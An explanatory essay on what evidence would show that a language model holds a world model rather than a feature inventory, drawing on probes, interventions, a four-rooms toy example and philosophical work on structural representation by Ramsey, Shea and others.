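# What evidence would show that a language model has a world model rather than a feature inventory

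## Features, probes and the question of a world model

In research on language models, a world model is a set of internal states that represents a domain, such as the squares of a game board, the streets of a city, or the people in a story and their locations. Researchers disagree on how much structure those states need and how the language model has to use them. A feature inventory is a collection of states that each respond to some property of the input but are not known to have relations that mirror those in the domain. Researchers can now read many facts out of language models, but they cannot tell from those facts alone whether they have found a world model or a feature inventory.

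### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. Engineers train it to predict text, a task that Millière and Buckner (2026) explain for philosophers in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, and training adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the trained network picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. Chatbots are trained further on example conversations and human ratings.

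Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then revise that vector, partly through attention, an operation that brings in information from other tokens. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer also takes its input from the stream, so layers pass information to later layers through it. This makes the stream a natural place to look for what the network has computed.

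A feature is a property of the input or the situation that a model encodes, usually as a direction in its activations. The idea is older than transformers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the standard illustration from early word vectors: take the vector for *king*, subtract *man*, add *woman*, and the result lies near *queen*. The step from male to female is roughly the same arrow in both pairs. Applied to the residual stream, the assumption is that an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

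$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d$ is the direction for one property and each $a$ is the strength with which that property is present. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition, but it pays a price. In a plane only two directions can stand at right angles. A third has to lean towards one of them, and a reading along it then picks up some of its neighbour.

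A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. For example, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" takes *are* rather than *is* because "keys" is plural. To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher trains it on the activations for many such phrases, each labeled singular or plural, and then tests it on new phrases. If the probe labels these correctly, the activations contain information about number, though the network may not use it.

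Researchers build a *feature dictionary* without choosing a property first. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to find a long list of directions such that each activation vector is approximately the sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each direction responds to.

An *intervention* is an edit to the activations while the network is running. A researcher might remove only the part that encodes the plural and check whether the verb changes. If *are* turns into *is*, that is evidence that the network was relying on the plural information.

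### Four rooms

A small example shows the difference between a world model and a feature inventory. Four rooms form a square, with A in the north-west corner, B in the north-east, C in the south-east and D in the south-west. Each room has doors only to its two neighbours. A walker starts in A and goes from room to room, and only the moves are recorded. The task is to predict which moves are legal at each point, which is next-token prediction with a vocabulary of four tokens.

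Two systems can identify the legal moves. The *pattern system* has a detector for each pattern of up to three recent moves, and each detector is connected to an answer. Fifteen detectors cover every possible walk of three moves or fewer, including the walk with no moves. The *position system* has a single variable for the current room and a table of the eight steps that the doors allow (for example, going east from A leads to B). After each move, it looks up the new room in the table and finds the legal moves listed for that room.

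| Moves so far | Room | Legal next moves | Pattern system | Position system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | east, south | east, south | east, south |
| east | B | south, west | south, west | south, west |
| south, east | C | north, west | north, west | north, west |
| east, west, east | B | south, west | south, west | south, west |
| south, east, west, east | C | north, west | south, west (wrong) | north, west |

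Nobody could tell the systems apart by their predictions on walks of three moves or fewer. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) states the general point for closed domains such as games, that perfect next-token prediction does not imply a perfect internal model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) add in *World Modeling in Transformers* that poor predictions do not prove that the internal map is poor, because behaviour underdetermines mechanism. The map may be sound and the machinery for locating oneself on it faulty.

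The systems make different predictions in the last row of the table. The final three moves there are east, west, east, so the same detector fires as in the row above, and the pattern system predicts a door to the south where there is a wall. Adding detectors that cover more moves only delays the error, because a walker can go south once and then move between D and C until the southward move is too old for any detector to cover. A simple fix is to remember only the latest east-or-west move and the latest north-or-south move, but these give the walker's column and row, so a system that remembers them is tracking position.

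If someone shuts the door between B and C, the position system needs one correction to its table, removing the step in each direction, and its predictions are then right again on every route. In the pattern system, four of the detectors that can still fire now give a wrong answer, and each has to be corrected separately. The systems also differ when someone has a new question about the same rooms, such as the shortest way back to A. The position system can answer it with a short search through its table, because it already stores the current room and the doors. The pattern system needs a new wire for each detector, put in by someone who already knows the answers.

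A carelessly used probe would miss all of this. The probe could read whether the walker is in B from the pattern system just by adding up the outputs of the five detectors whose walks end in B, and it would never be wrong on familiar walks. A researcher who stopped there could report that the system encodes the current room, which is true only in a weak sense. A trained network could also combine the two approaches, tracking position for part of the domain and using stored patterns for the rest.

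### Where the idea of an inner model comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. By a model he meant any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies into a result that rises and falls as the water does. On Craik's account, reasoning translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates those back into events. An engineer can therefore work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building the bridge. Craik conceded that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. The position system is a model in Craik's sense, but the pattern system is not, because although it translates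 at both ends, none of the steps in between work the way the rooms do.

Five years later Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes, drew a contrast similar to the one between the two systems. "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" describes his opponents as treating the nervous system as a telephone switchboard that connects incoming stimuli to outgoing responses. Tolman compared it instead to a control room, where incoming impulses form a tentative map of routes and surroundings. Psychologists commonly cite the article as the founding text on mental maps, but Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's map was a metaphor for causal relationships, not a claim about a map-like representation in the animal. Craik is therefore the safer precedent for the idea of a world model.

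### Surface statistics or a model of the process

The question of world models in language models grew out of an argument about meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. In its thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islanders and becomes very good at predicting one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word *stick* with any stick.

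Strictly speaking, that argument is about how words connect to things. A system could track the four rooms without error and still have nothing that connects its states to an actual building. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) made the dispute testable by experiment. It contrasted "surface statistics", meaning a large stock of correlations that capture nothing about what causes one move to follow another, with a world model, an understandable model of the process that produces the moves. The experiments used a small transformer trained only on moves from the board game Othello.

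Kenneth Li explained the reasoning with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out Othello moves, never sees the board, and starts calling legal moves itself. One day the players find seeds on the windowsill arranged in the pattern of the current game. This discovery corresponds to a successful probe, but the players still can't be sure that the crow uses the seeds. One of them then rearranges a few, which corresponds to an intervention, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

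Researchers disagree about whether language models learn world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the success of these systems to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training data. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* compares these views and describes a ranking by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table contains answers only to stored queries. A map of the solar system also shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery shows where the planets will be relative to one another at later times. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. On that scale, the pattern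 system is a look-up table and the position system is something like an orrery, so saying only that a system "has a world model" doesn't specify which level is meant.

The fact that a network learned by predicting strings does not show that it can represent only strings, and no experiment is needed to see this. Millière and Buckner, in the 2026 survey, call the sceptical inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, compare it to concluding that people can represent only acoustic patterns because they learn language from sound. The position system is a small example of the same point, since its only purpose is to predict moves. These arguments don't show that any particular language model represents more than strings, and Futrell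 and Mahowald say that whether one does is an empirical matter.

The empirical dispute has meanwhile narrowed. Researchers can decode where a city is or when a person lived from a language model's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines whether the same decoders would do as well on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. If they would, the decoding reflects how people use words, and the case for a world model needs other evidence.

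### Why the answer matters

A system that relies on patterns can perform flawlessly until conditions change, then fail in a way its past performance gave no reason to expect. Mitchell describes an image classifier trained to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. The malignant lesions in the training photographs were more likely to appear with a ruler, so the network treated rulers as a sign of cancer. Anyone who knew this could have predicted its mistakes, but measuring its accuracy on similar photographs would never have revealed the problem. The stakes are higher with language models because people use them in situations that no test set covers. An engineer who knows how a model works has some idea of which changes will matter. In the four-rooms example, the engineer could predict that a long walk would make one system fail but not the other.

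The other reason concerns goals. An agent that chooses an action for its expected outcome needs a way to predict that outcome, and Craik already thought an inner model could provide one. An organism with a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and choose the best. The model predicts the outcomes, but the organism also needs a way to rank them. Given a hypothetical move east, the position system will produce room B without anyone having walked there, but nothing in it ranks B above D. Evidence that a system has a world model is therefore not enough to show that it has a goal.

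Apparent pursuit of a goal is also weak evidence of a map. If we rewired the pattern system so that each detector triggered a step towards C, the walker would head for C on every familiar route, even though no state in the system stood for C. If the door between B and C were then shut, a walker in B would keep trying it, whereas a system that searched its own table of doors for a route to C would turn back and go through A and D.

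## What cognitive science requires of an internal model

Each detector in the pattern system fires after a particular sequence of moves, and a wire turns the firing into an answer. Philosophers of cognitive science have long disagreed about whether a state that only responds to an input and triggers an output represents anything. Their dispute helps experimenters because both sides had to specify what a map does that a set of triggers doesn't.

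### Detectors as relays

William Ramsey asked in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) what job a state must do inside a system to count as a representation. Facchin (2021) sets out Ramsey's case against detectors, which philosophers also call receptors or indicators, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. A state $V$ indicates a condition $T$ if $T is more likely given $V$, so that $P(T \mid V) > P(T)$. $V$ is a detector if a designer, natural selection or learning put it into the system because it indicates $T$.

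The firing pin of a gun fits this description. When the pin touches the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths fit pins because of that link. But we can fully explain how the gun works by describing how each part pushes the next, and saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey thought the same of the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature and switches the furnace, and of neurons that fire at one kind of stimulus, because they also just pass a cause along, as a relay does.

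A map, by contrast, lets its user compare two routes without having been on either. The user looks at how the marks are arranged, and the comparison is correct because that arrangement matches the layout of the land. Ramsey accepted internal states that work like this as representations. They are usually called structural representations, meaning sets of internal states whose relations mirror relations in a domain and which the system uses because they do.

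### Mappings that preserve relations

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines the mirroring precisely. Take some internal states $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a relation $V$ among them, and some things in the world with a relation $H$ among them. The states correspond structurally to the things if there is a function $f$ from states to things such that, for every pair of states,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

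If two states may share one thing, the mapping is a homomorphism. If each thing has exactly one state, it is an isomorphism.

The position system passes this test. Its variable has four values, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and $f$ pairs them with rooms A, B, C and D. $V$ holds when the table lists a step from one value to another, and $H$ holds when a door leads from one room to another. There are sixteen ordered pairs of values. The table lists a step for eight of them, and doors connect the corresponding eight pairs of rooms. The other eight, four for diagonally opposite rooms and four for a room paired with itself, have neither a step nor a door.

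Preserving the doors constrains the pairing less than it seems to. Four values can be paired with four rooms in 24 ways, and eight of them preserve the doors, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn or a flip. If the directions also have to match, so that a step labelled "east" goes with a door on the east side, only one pairing works. A correspondence gives more information about a domain when it has to preserve several relations at once.

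### Why correspondence is cheap

The definition doesn't specify which relations can serve as $V$, and this is a serious gap. The mathematician Max Newman found it in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. If there are enough objects, someone can always define a relation among them that has the required structure. So if we know only that such a relation exists, we know little more than how many objects there are.

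If we stipulate that $V$ holds between two states whenever $H$ holds between the things assigned to them, the formula above is true by definition for any $f$.

Even the pattern system can pass in this way. We can assign each of its fifteen detectors to the room where its walk ends, which gives three to A, five to B, two to C and five to D, and call two detectors "linked" if their rooms share a door. The links then match the doors, but nothing in the system responds to them. Shea makes the same point with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under some mapping, they already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India began. The surveyors produced a correspondence that people could use, between distances on paper, which readers take in easily, and distances on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

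### Exploitation

Shea's answer, which goes back to *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), is to count only the correspondences that a system exploits. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the internal relation (causal sensitivity). The second is whether the system does better at its tasks because that relation matches the domain (success relevance).

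Shea's example of a failure of causal sensitivity is the colour of neurons. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in hue and that, under some mapping, these differences mirror a relation among the objects around a person. No process in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the correspondence has no effect. Williams adds a case that fails only on success relevance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own patterns, but their match with the asteroids does not help the frog catch flies.

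Place cells are an example of a correspondence that an animal does exploit. They are neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular part of a familiar space. An observer can tell very accurately where the rat is from the activity of a few dozen of them. Shea argues that this does not yet show that the rat has a map. A rat could learn to pull a lever in the top right corner from only the cell for that corner, without using any relation between cells. The cells also aren't arranged in the brain in the order of the places where they fire.

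The evidence for a map came from relations between the cells. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, they fire in sequences that retrace routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they fire in sequences that follow the route it is about to take, often towards food. Shea supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest, which is consistent with the current evidence but not established by it. If so, co-activation between cells represents nearness between locations, and the rat reaches the food efficiently because the two match. A probe would have decoded location from these cells even if they were not related or used in this way.

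The sensitivity also has to be systematic. The system must treat the co-activation of any two cells as one step of a route; otherwise it is only responding to a collection of special cases. This is a stronger requirement than having structure and causal influence as separate conditions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) lists them that way, among five conditions on representation. A system could have states that mirror a domain and states that affect its behaviour, even if the mirroring itself made no difference to that behaviour.

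Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, propose an experimental test of success relevance. They ask whether intervening on how closely a map resembles its territory changes how well the map's user succeeds. In their thought experiment, someone distorts the co-activation pattern of a rat that knows a maze. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should find food less often as the distortion increases.

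A critic could say that the similarity is idle here, since the experimenter touched only the map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a change to the map changes what the rat does, but whether this helps or hurts depends on the maze. The door between B and C makes the point in miniature:

| | Door between B and C open | Door between B and C shut |
|---|---|---|
| Step between $b$ and $c$ in the table | predictions right | predicts a door where there is a wall |
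| Step between $b$ and $c$ removed | misses a real door | predictions right |

Whether the predictions will be right depends on whether the table matches the building, so judging them requires examining both.

The test has limits, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski concede, because a more faithful map helps only up to a point. Extra detail takes time to process and can fit noise. Facchin adds that people with mildly over-optimistic beliefs often do better than people with accurate ones, so success does not always increase with accuracy. Facchin also points out that a firing pin passes a crude version of the test, because the less the pin's position matches the trigger's, the more erratically the gun fires. An experimenter therefore has to distort relations between states, because distorting a single state would show only that something depends on it.

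### Six criteria

Exploitation covers only part of what people have wanted from an internal model. Authors have set different requirements, often for different purposes, and have not agreed on a single list. Six requirements recur often enough to be worth testing separately.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Structure | Relations among the internal states mirror relations in the domain. |
| Dynamics | The states change under events and actions as the domain does. |
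| Use | Later processing responds to the internal relations, and success depends on their matching the domain. |
| Decoupling | The system can run the states without current input from what they stand for. |
| Recombination | The parts of the states can combine to stand for situations the system has never met. |
| Re-use | The same states serve several tasks. |

Shea defines a correspondence of structure, and counting is a human example. To a small child, the words "one", "two", "three" are only sounds, but once the child has learned them by rote, each tends to call up the next. This relation between the words mirrors a relation between numbers, and Shea notes that later processing can then make use of it.

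A street plan has structure but lacks *dynamics*, because nothing on the paper moves when its owner walks. Craik required a working model to have both. A rat that finds its way without landmarks needs an internal position that shifts by the right amount when its body moves. The test is whether updating the internal state and then reading off the place gives the same result as letting the rat move and then looking at where it is. In the four rooms, the two results agree for every move the doors allow.

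*Use* here means the same as exploitation. The rat choosing a route by its place cells is an example. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and it is easy to define an ordering of the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator usually is. But according to Shea, the monkeys don't use this ordering. Each call sets off its own response, and no monkey has to compare one call with another.

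Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate *decoupling* by comparing two people crossing a city. One knows the way and turns left at the church and right at the second crossing, so the streets control the walk. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation, so what happens in the device largely controls the walk. Such a device can also plan next month's trip, or a trip that nobody will take, with nothing to react to. The firing of place cells during sleep is the animal counterpart. Besides occurring without input, the activity has to unfold as a real journey would, and the plan's success has to depend on that match.

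*Recombination* comes from work on thought and language. Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) holds that someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is tired can also think that Ann is tired. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the two thoughts share their parts. Maps recombine less freely than sentences. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's later work, contrasts structural representation with language-like thought, in which almost any subject can be paired with any predicate. A fair test of a map therefore requires only combinations that its kind of structure can express.

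Even a simple ordering lets someone infer how two items are related without having studied them as a pair. Shea uses the mnemonic "will a jolly man make a jolly visitor?", whose words give the initials of the first eight US presidents in order. Someone who has learned it can work out that Van Buren came long after Washington. The order of the seven neighbouring pairs determines the order of all 28 possible pairs.

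*Re-use* is close to what the philosopher Chris Swoyer called surrogative reasoning, in which people reason directly about a representation and apply their conclusions to the thing it depicts. The classic evidence from animals is latent learning. Tolman's 1948 article describes an experiment in which some rats ran a maze once a day for six days without finding food, and kept entering blind alleys. After they found food at the end on the seventh day, their errors dropped abruptly, so they must have been learning about the maze before then. The result shows that what they had learned was not tied to a rewarded response, but it doesn't show that they had stored it as a map, so re-use and structure need separate tests.

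A toy car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins meets four of the criteria but fails recombination and re-use. In Shea's description, a pin moves along a slit in a card as the car advances, and the pin's position steers the wheels. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets round without touching the sides. The car has no sensors, so someone has to start it with the pin in the right place. The card has structure, the pin's progress gives the car its dynamics, a badly cut slit would send the car into the wall, and the car runs without input from the track. But nothing in the car can use the card to find a short cut or to join half of one track to half of another.

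### The thermometer problem

The column in a thermometer is longer when the air is hotter, so the order of its lengths matches the order of temperatures, and nobody had to invent an artificial relation to get that match. If this is enough for a structural representation, then detectors are structural representations too, and the distinction that began with Ramsey no longer separates the two.

Several philosophers have reached that or a similar conclusion. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that even plants have structural representations, so they can't be what distinguishes minds, and that thinking about absent things requires a richer notion. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, hold that the two differ only in degree. They deny that structural representations better explain how content affects behaviour or what makes content determinate.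 Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, puts thermometers and maps in one family, with the thermometer as a typical one-dimensional member.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer with the example of a thermostat whose strip has been scrambled, so that its shape at 33 °C is more like its shape at 17 °C than its shape at 34 °C. The house stays just as warm as long as each temperature still produces its own shape and each shape still sets the furnace correctly. In an ordinary strip, similar temperatures do produce similar shapes, but the thermostat doesn't need that ordering to work. On this view, a detector only needs to be in the right state at the right time, however that state relates to its other states.

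Facchin objects to the phrase "at the right time." If the temperature passes through three values in turn but the strip takes on the corresponding shapes in a different order, the furnace does go wrong. So at least one relation among a detector's states, their order in time, has to match the world for the device to succeed, and every working detector meets this requirement. Facchin applies this to the vervets too, since some monkeys would die if the order of the calls did not follow the order of the predators.

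Facchin also does not think that decoupling preserves the distinction. He describes a robot that had to keep a moving target in view. One of its touch detectors fed its own noisy output back into itself, and when the target was out of sight, this set off a turning movement to look for it without any outside prompt.

Facchin's most troublesome example is a smoke alarm in an imagined building where fires also give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor, out of reach of the detector on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire keeps the circuit closed, so a longer fire leaves both more fumes and more charge. After the fire, the capacitor slowly discharges and keeps the alarm ringing while the ventilation clears the room. The charge tracks the fumes without any contact with them, and the alarm stops at the right moment only if both run out together. With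 a timer and a heat sensor added to catch false alarms, the capacitor meets all four conditions that Gładziejewski had proposed elsewhere: similarity, guidance of action, decoupling and detectable error, but Facchin concludes that it is still a battery.

The argument from timing is weaker than the one from the capacitor. If the strip's state matches the temperature at every moment, its states must also occur in the right order. No experiment could disturb that order while preserving the individual matches, so none could show that the order has an effect of its own. In the position system, an experimenter can change the order separately. Suppose one entry in its table is changed so that a step east from $a$ leads to $c$ instead of $b$. Every value still goes with the correct legal moves for its own room, but after walking east from A into B, the system predicts doors to the north and west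 when they are actually to the south and west. This is possible because the position system receives only the word "east" and uses its table to determine the next state, whereas the temperature of the room determines the order of the thermostat's states.

Many proposed structural representations in neural networks consist in how the network changes over time, so Facchin would rightly object to a rule that excluded resemblances in time. The edit to the table doesn't need such a rule, because it tests whether an internal relation helps to produce the order.

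Shea's related reply distinguishes an organised set of signs, which vary systematically with what they stand for but are used one at a time, from a structural representation, in which several parts contribute to one episode of behaviour. A thermometer's readings are used one at a time, since nothing in a thermostat compares this morning's with last night's. Honeybee dances are organised signs. They vary systematically with the direction of nectar, so a slightly wrong dance still sends the other bees roughly the right way, but a bee acts on only one dance at a time. Place cells form a structural representation because several of them contribute to planning one route. Shea also imagines a new place cell that has no sensitivity to location and is connected to the network only through its links with other cells. It would stand for a place because of those links, whereas a detector that responded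 to nothing would detect nothing. In this case at least, the difference between a structural representation and a set of detectors looks like a difference in kind.

The robot's search is also a weak counterexample, because the robot turned in response to noise that resembled nothing about the target. The capacitor is harder to dismiss, because its discharge resembles the clearing of the fumes and the alarm works because of that resemblance. It seems better to accept the capacitor as a very small model of a single quantity. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski already place structural representations on a continuum. They vary in how complex their relations are, what operations the system performs on them, how far they can run without input and how flexibly other parts of the system use them. Facchin would say that a notion of representation broad enough to include capacitors explains nothing about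 cognition.

Facchin may be right about the concept, but an experimenter doesn't have to settle that question. Each criterion still identifies a difference between systems. The capacitor has one-dimensional structure, dynamics, use and decoupling, but it has no parts to recombine and serves only one task. The thermostat's strip has only the ordering, which nothing exploits. The six criteria leave out detectable error because, as Facchin points out, nobody has given a good reason why a state should need it in order to represent something.

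The objection does make some structures weaker evidence of a model than others. Any quantity that rises with another will produce an ordered line of states, so ordered states for dates or temperatures are weak evidence. A network of rooms and doors is harder to get from a single graded detector, and it can be tested by editing one link and checking whether the system's routes through that link change.

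## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

Under some definitions, every language model has a world model. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, define a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the next state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that any language model fits this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the rule adds the token to the text. The pattern system fits it too, because it can extend a string of moves. No experiment could count against the claim that a language model has a world model in this sense, and the claim is about text rather than rooms.

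The term "world model" can also refer to a language model's output, regardless of the internal states that produced it. For example, the survey *World Models* (2026) describes programs that ask a language model to predict in words what a web page will do if they click something, and then decide whether to click.

Evidence can count against a claim about internal states only if the researcher specifies the domain, which of its states and relations the network should mirror, which inputs the claim covers, which of the six criteria it asserts, and what else could explain the results. For the four rooms, the claim might be that on walks of up to fifty moves from room A, the activations contain a state for the current room, each legal move takes that state to the state for the next room, and the system predicts the legal moves from it. The rival explanation is that the network has a set of detectors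 for the last three moves.

If the claim left out the length of the walks, its defender could answer every failure by retreating to shorter ones. The rival matters because a result $E$ favours the map over the rival only if

$$P(E \mid \text{map}) > P(E \mid \text{rival}).$$

A correct prediction after the single move "east" has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so it does not favor either. The walk "south, east, west, east" can distinguish them because the two systems predict different doors.

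It is also easy to pick a rival explanation that is too weak, such as one hardly anyone believes, that a large language model is one enormous table of stored answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a more plausible alternative, a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality working in parallel. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92 while others compute its final digits. Evidence against a table of memorised sums would not rule out this explanation.

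### A state that a simple function can read

The most careful attempt at a testable definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They start with a world $W$, which here is the building with the walker in it. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world into the input $X$, the recorded moves. The network's earlier layers, $f_1$, turn $X$ into activations $Z$, and its later layers, $f_2$, turn $Z$ into the output $Y$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $g$ from $Z$ to $M$ and $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$, such that for every state $w$ of the world

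$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

For the rooms, $M$ could be a pair of numbers giving the walker's column and row. The function $\varphi_1$ gives the pair that an observer in the building would write down, and $g$ is a probe that computes a pair from the activations. The equation holds if the two pairs match.

Without the restriction to simple functions, we could pick an arbitrary $g$ and define $\varphi_1$ as its output. A powerful enough $g$ could also compute the room from activations that held only a record of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore fix the permitted functions in advance, for example by allowing only linear ones. For $\varphi_1$ they often have to settle for functions that a person can understand, a criterion they admit is vague.

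This restriction is still needed when researchers use interventions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In the tests they examined, a researcher copies part of the activations from one input into the run on another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. A map between the activations and the algorithm's variables determines which part to copy. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. They also got a perfect match on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though the models could not do the task.

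### Ruling out trivial cases

Even with simple functions, the equation can hold for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues add several conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Without this condition, a network would get credit for information that it had only passed along. City locations may be such a case, since counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough linear map of geography. Another example comes from a theorem by Floris Takens, which shows that if an instrument records a single quantity from a system with $n$ dimensions, then under mild conditions $2n + 1$ successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's whole state. A network trained to predict the next reading could therefore seem to have reconstructed the hidden system when its input already contained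 the reconstruction.

A world model is *emergent* if a function can read it from the network's internal layers but no equally simple function could read it from the output. This excludes properties that the task itself demands. If engineers train a network to classify reviews as favourable or hostile, we would expect to find that information in its middle layers.

The four rooms fail both conditions. Number the columns and rows from zero, starting at room A. Because the walker never goes through a wall,

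$$\text{column} = n_{\text{east}} - n_{\text{west}}, \qquad \text{row} = n_{\text{south}} - n_{\text{north}},$$

where each $n$ counts the moves made in that direction. A linear function of the input therefore gives the room. The output gives it too, since the walker is in the eastern column exactly when west is a legal move, and in the southern row exactly when north is. So the position system's map is neither learned nor emergent in this technical sense, although it is plainly a map. The two conditions measure how much a successful probe tells us about the network, which is a separate matter from whether the network has a map. They also explain why Othello makes a better experiment than four rooms. A move in Othello can flip discs that players placed much earlier, so no tally of moves gives their colours, and a list of legal moves leaves many of the colours open.

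A probe may also read something that the later layers ignore. To exclude this, Li and colleagues pick out some aspect $A$ of the output, with a function $h$ from $Y$ to $A$. The model is *causal* if there is a function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ such that

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)),$$

and $A$ varies from one input to another. It is *causally complete* if $M$ determines the entire output, so that $f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z))$. They doubt that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT, but they think it possible in networks trained on small artificial tasks such as modular addition, which is addition that wraps round as the hours on a clock do.

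Finally, a model is *local* if the equations hold only for some states of the world. Calling a model local weakens the claim, so that a result about a few specially written stories isn't taken to cover everything the network reads. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. They also expect approximate matches, which they treat as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

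On walks of up to three moves, the pattern system has a local, causally complete world model. Its detectors supply $Z$, the probe that adds up each room's detectors supplies $g$, and the room determines the prediction. Switching off a detector for room A and switching on one for room B changes the predicted doors from A's to B's. The definition separates the two systems only on longer walks, where the room decoded from the pattern system's detectors is wrong.

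### A world model with one number in it

Li and colleagues apply their definition to an even smaller case, from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues trained a network to read more than 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time and predict the next byte from a running state of 4,096 numbers. One of those numbers tracked whether the text was favourable. A threshold on it alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the number at 1, the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote mostly hostile ones.

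In the definition's terms, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, $M$ is the reviewer's sentiment, and $g$ reads one number. The intervention shows that this world model is causal. It isn't complete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next letter. Whether it is learned depends on which functions we count as simple. If a simple function can read only a single number, the neuron easily counts as learned, because no single byte of a review gives its sentiment. But Radford and colleagues also report 91.87% for a classifier that uses sequences of up to three words. If we count that classifier as simple, most of what the neuron provides was already easy to get from the text.

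So a single detector can be a world model, even though it has no parts that could stand in relations to one another and its values are only ordered, from hostile to favourable. With a richer $M$, such as the column and row of a room, the points of $M$ have relations that match the domain because the researcher chose $M$ to have them. But none of the conditions requires later layers to respond to those relations, as exploitation does. Li and colleagues call their criteria relatively weak and leave the effects of actions to later work. Of the six criteria, a causal world model has to meet only part of one, use.

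### Stronger and graded definitions

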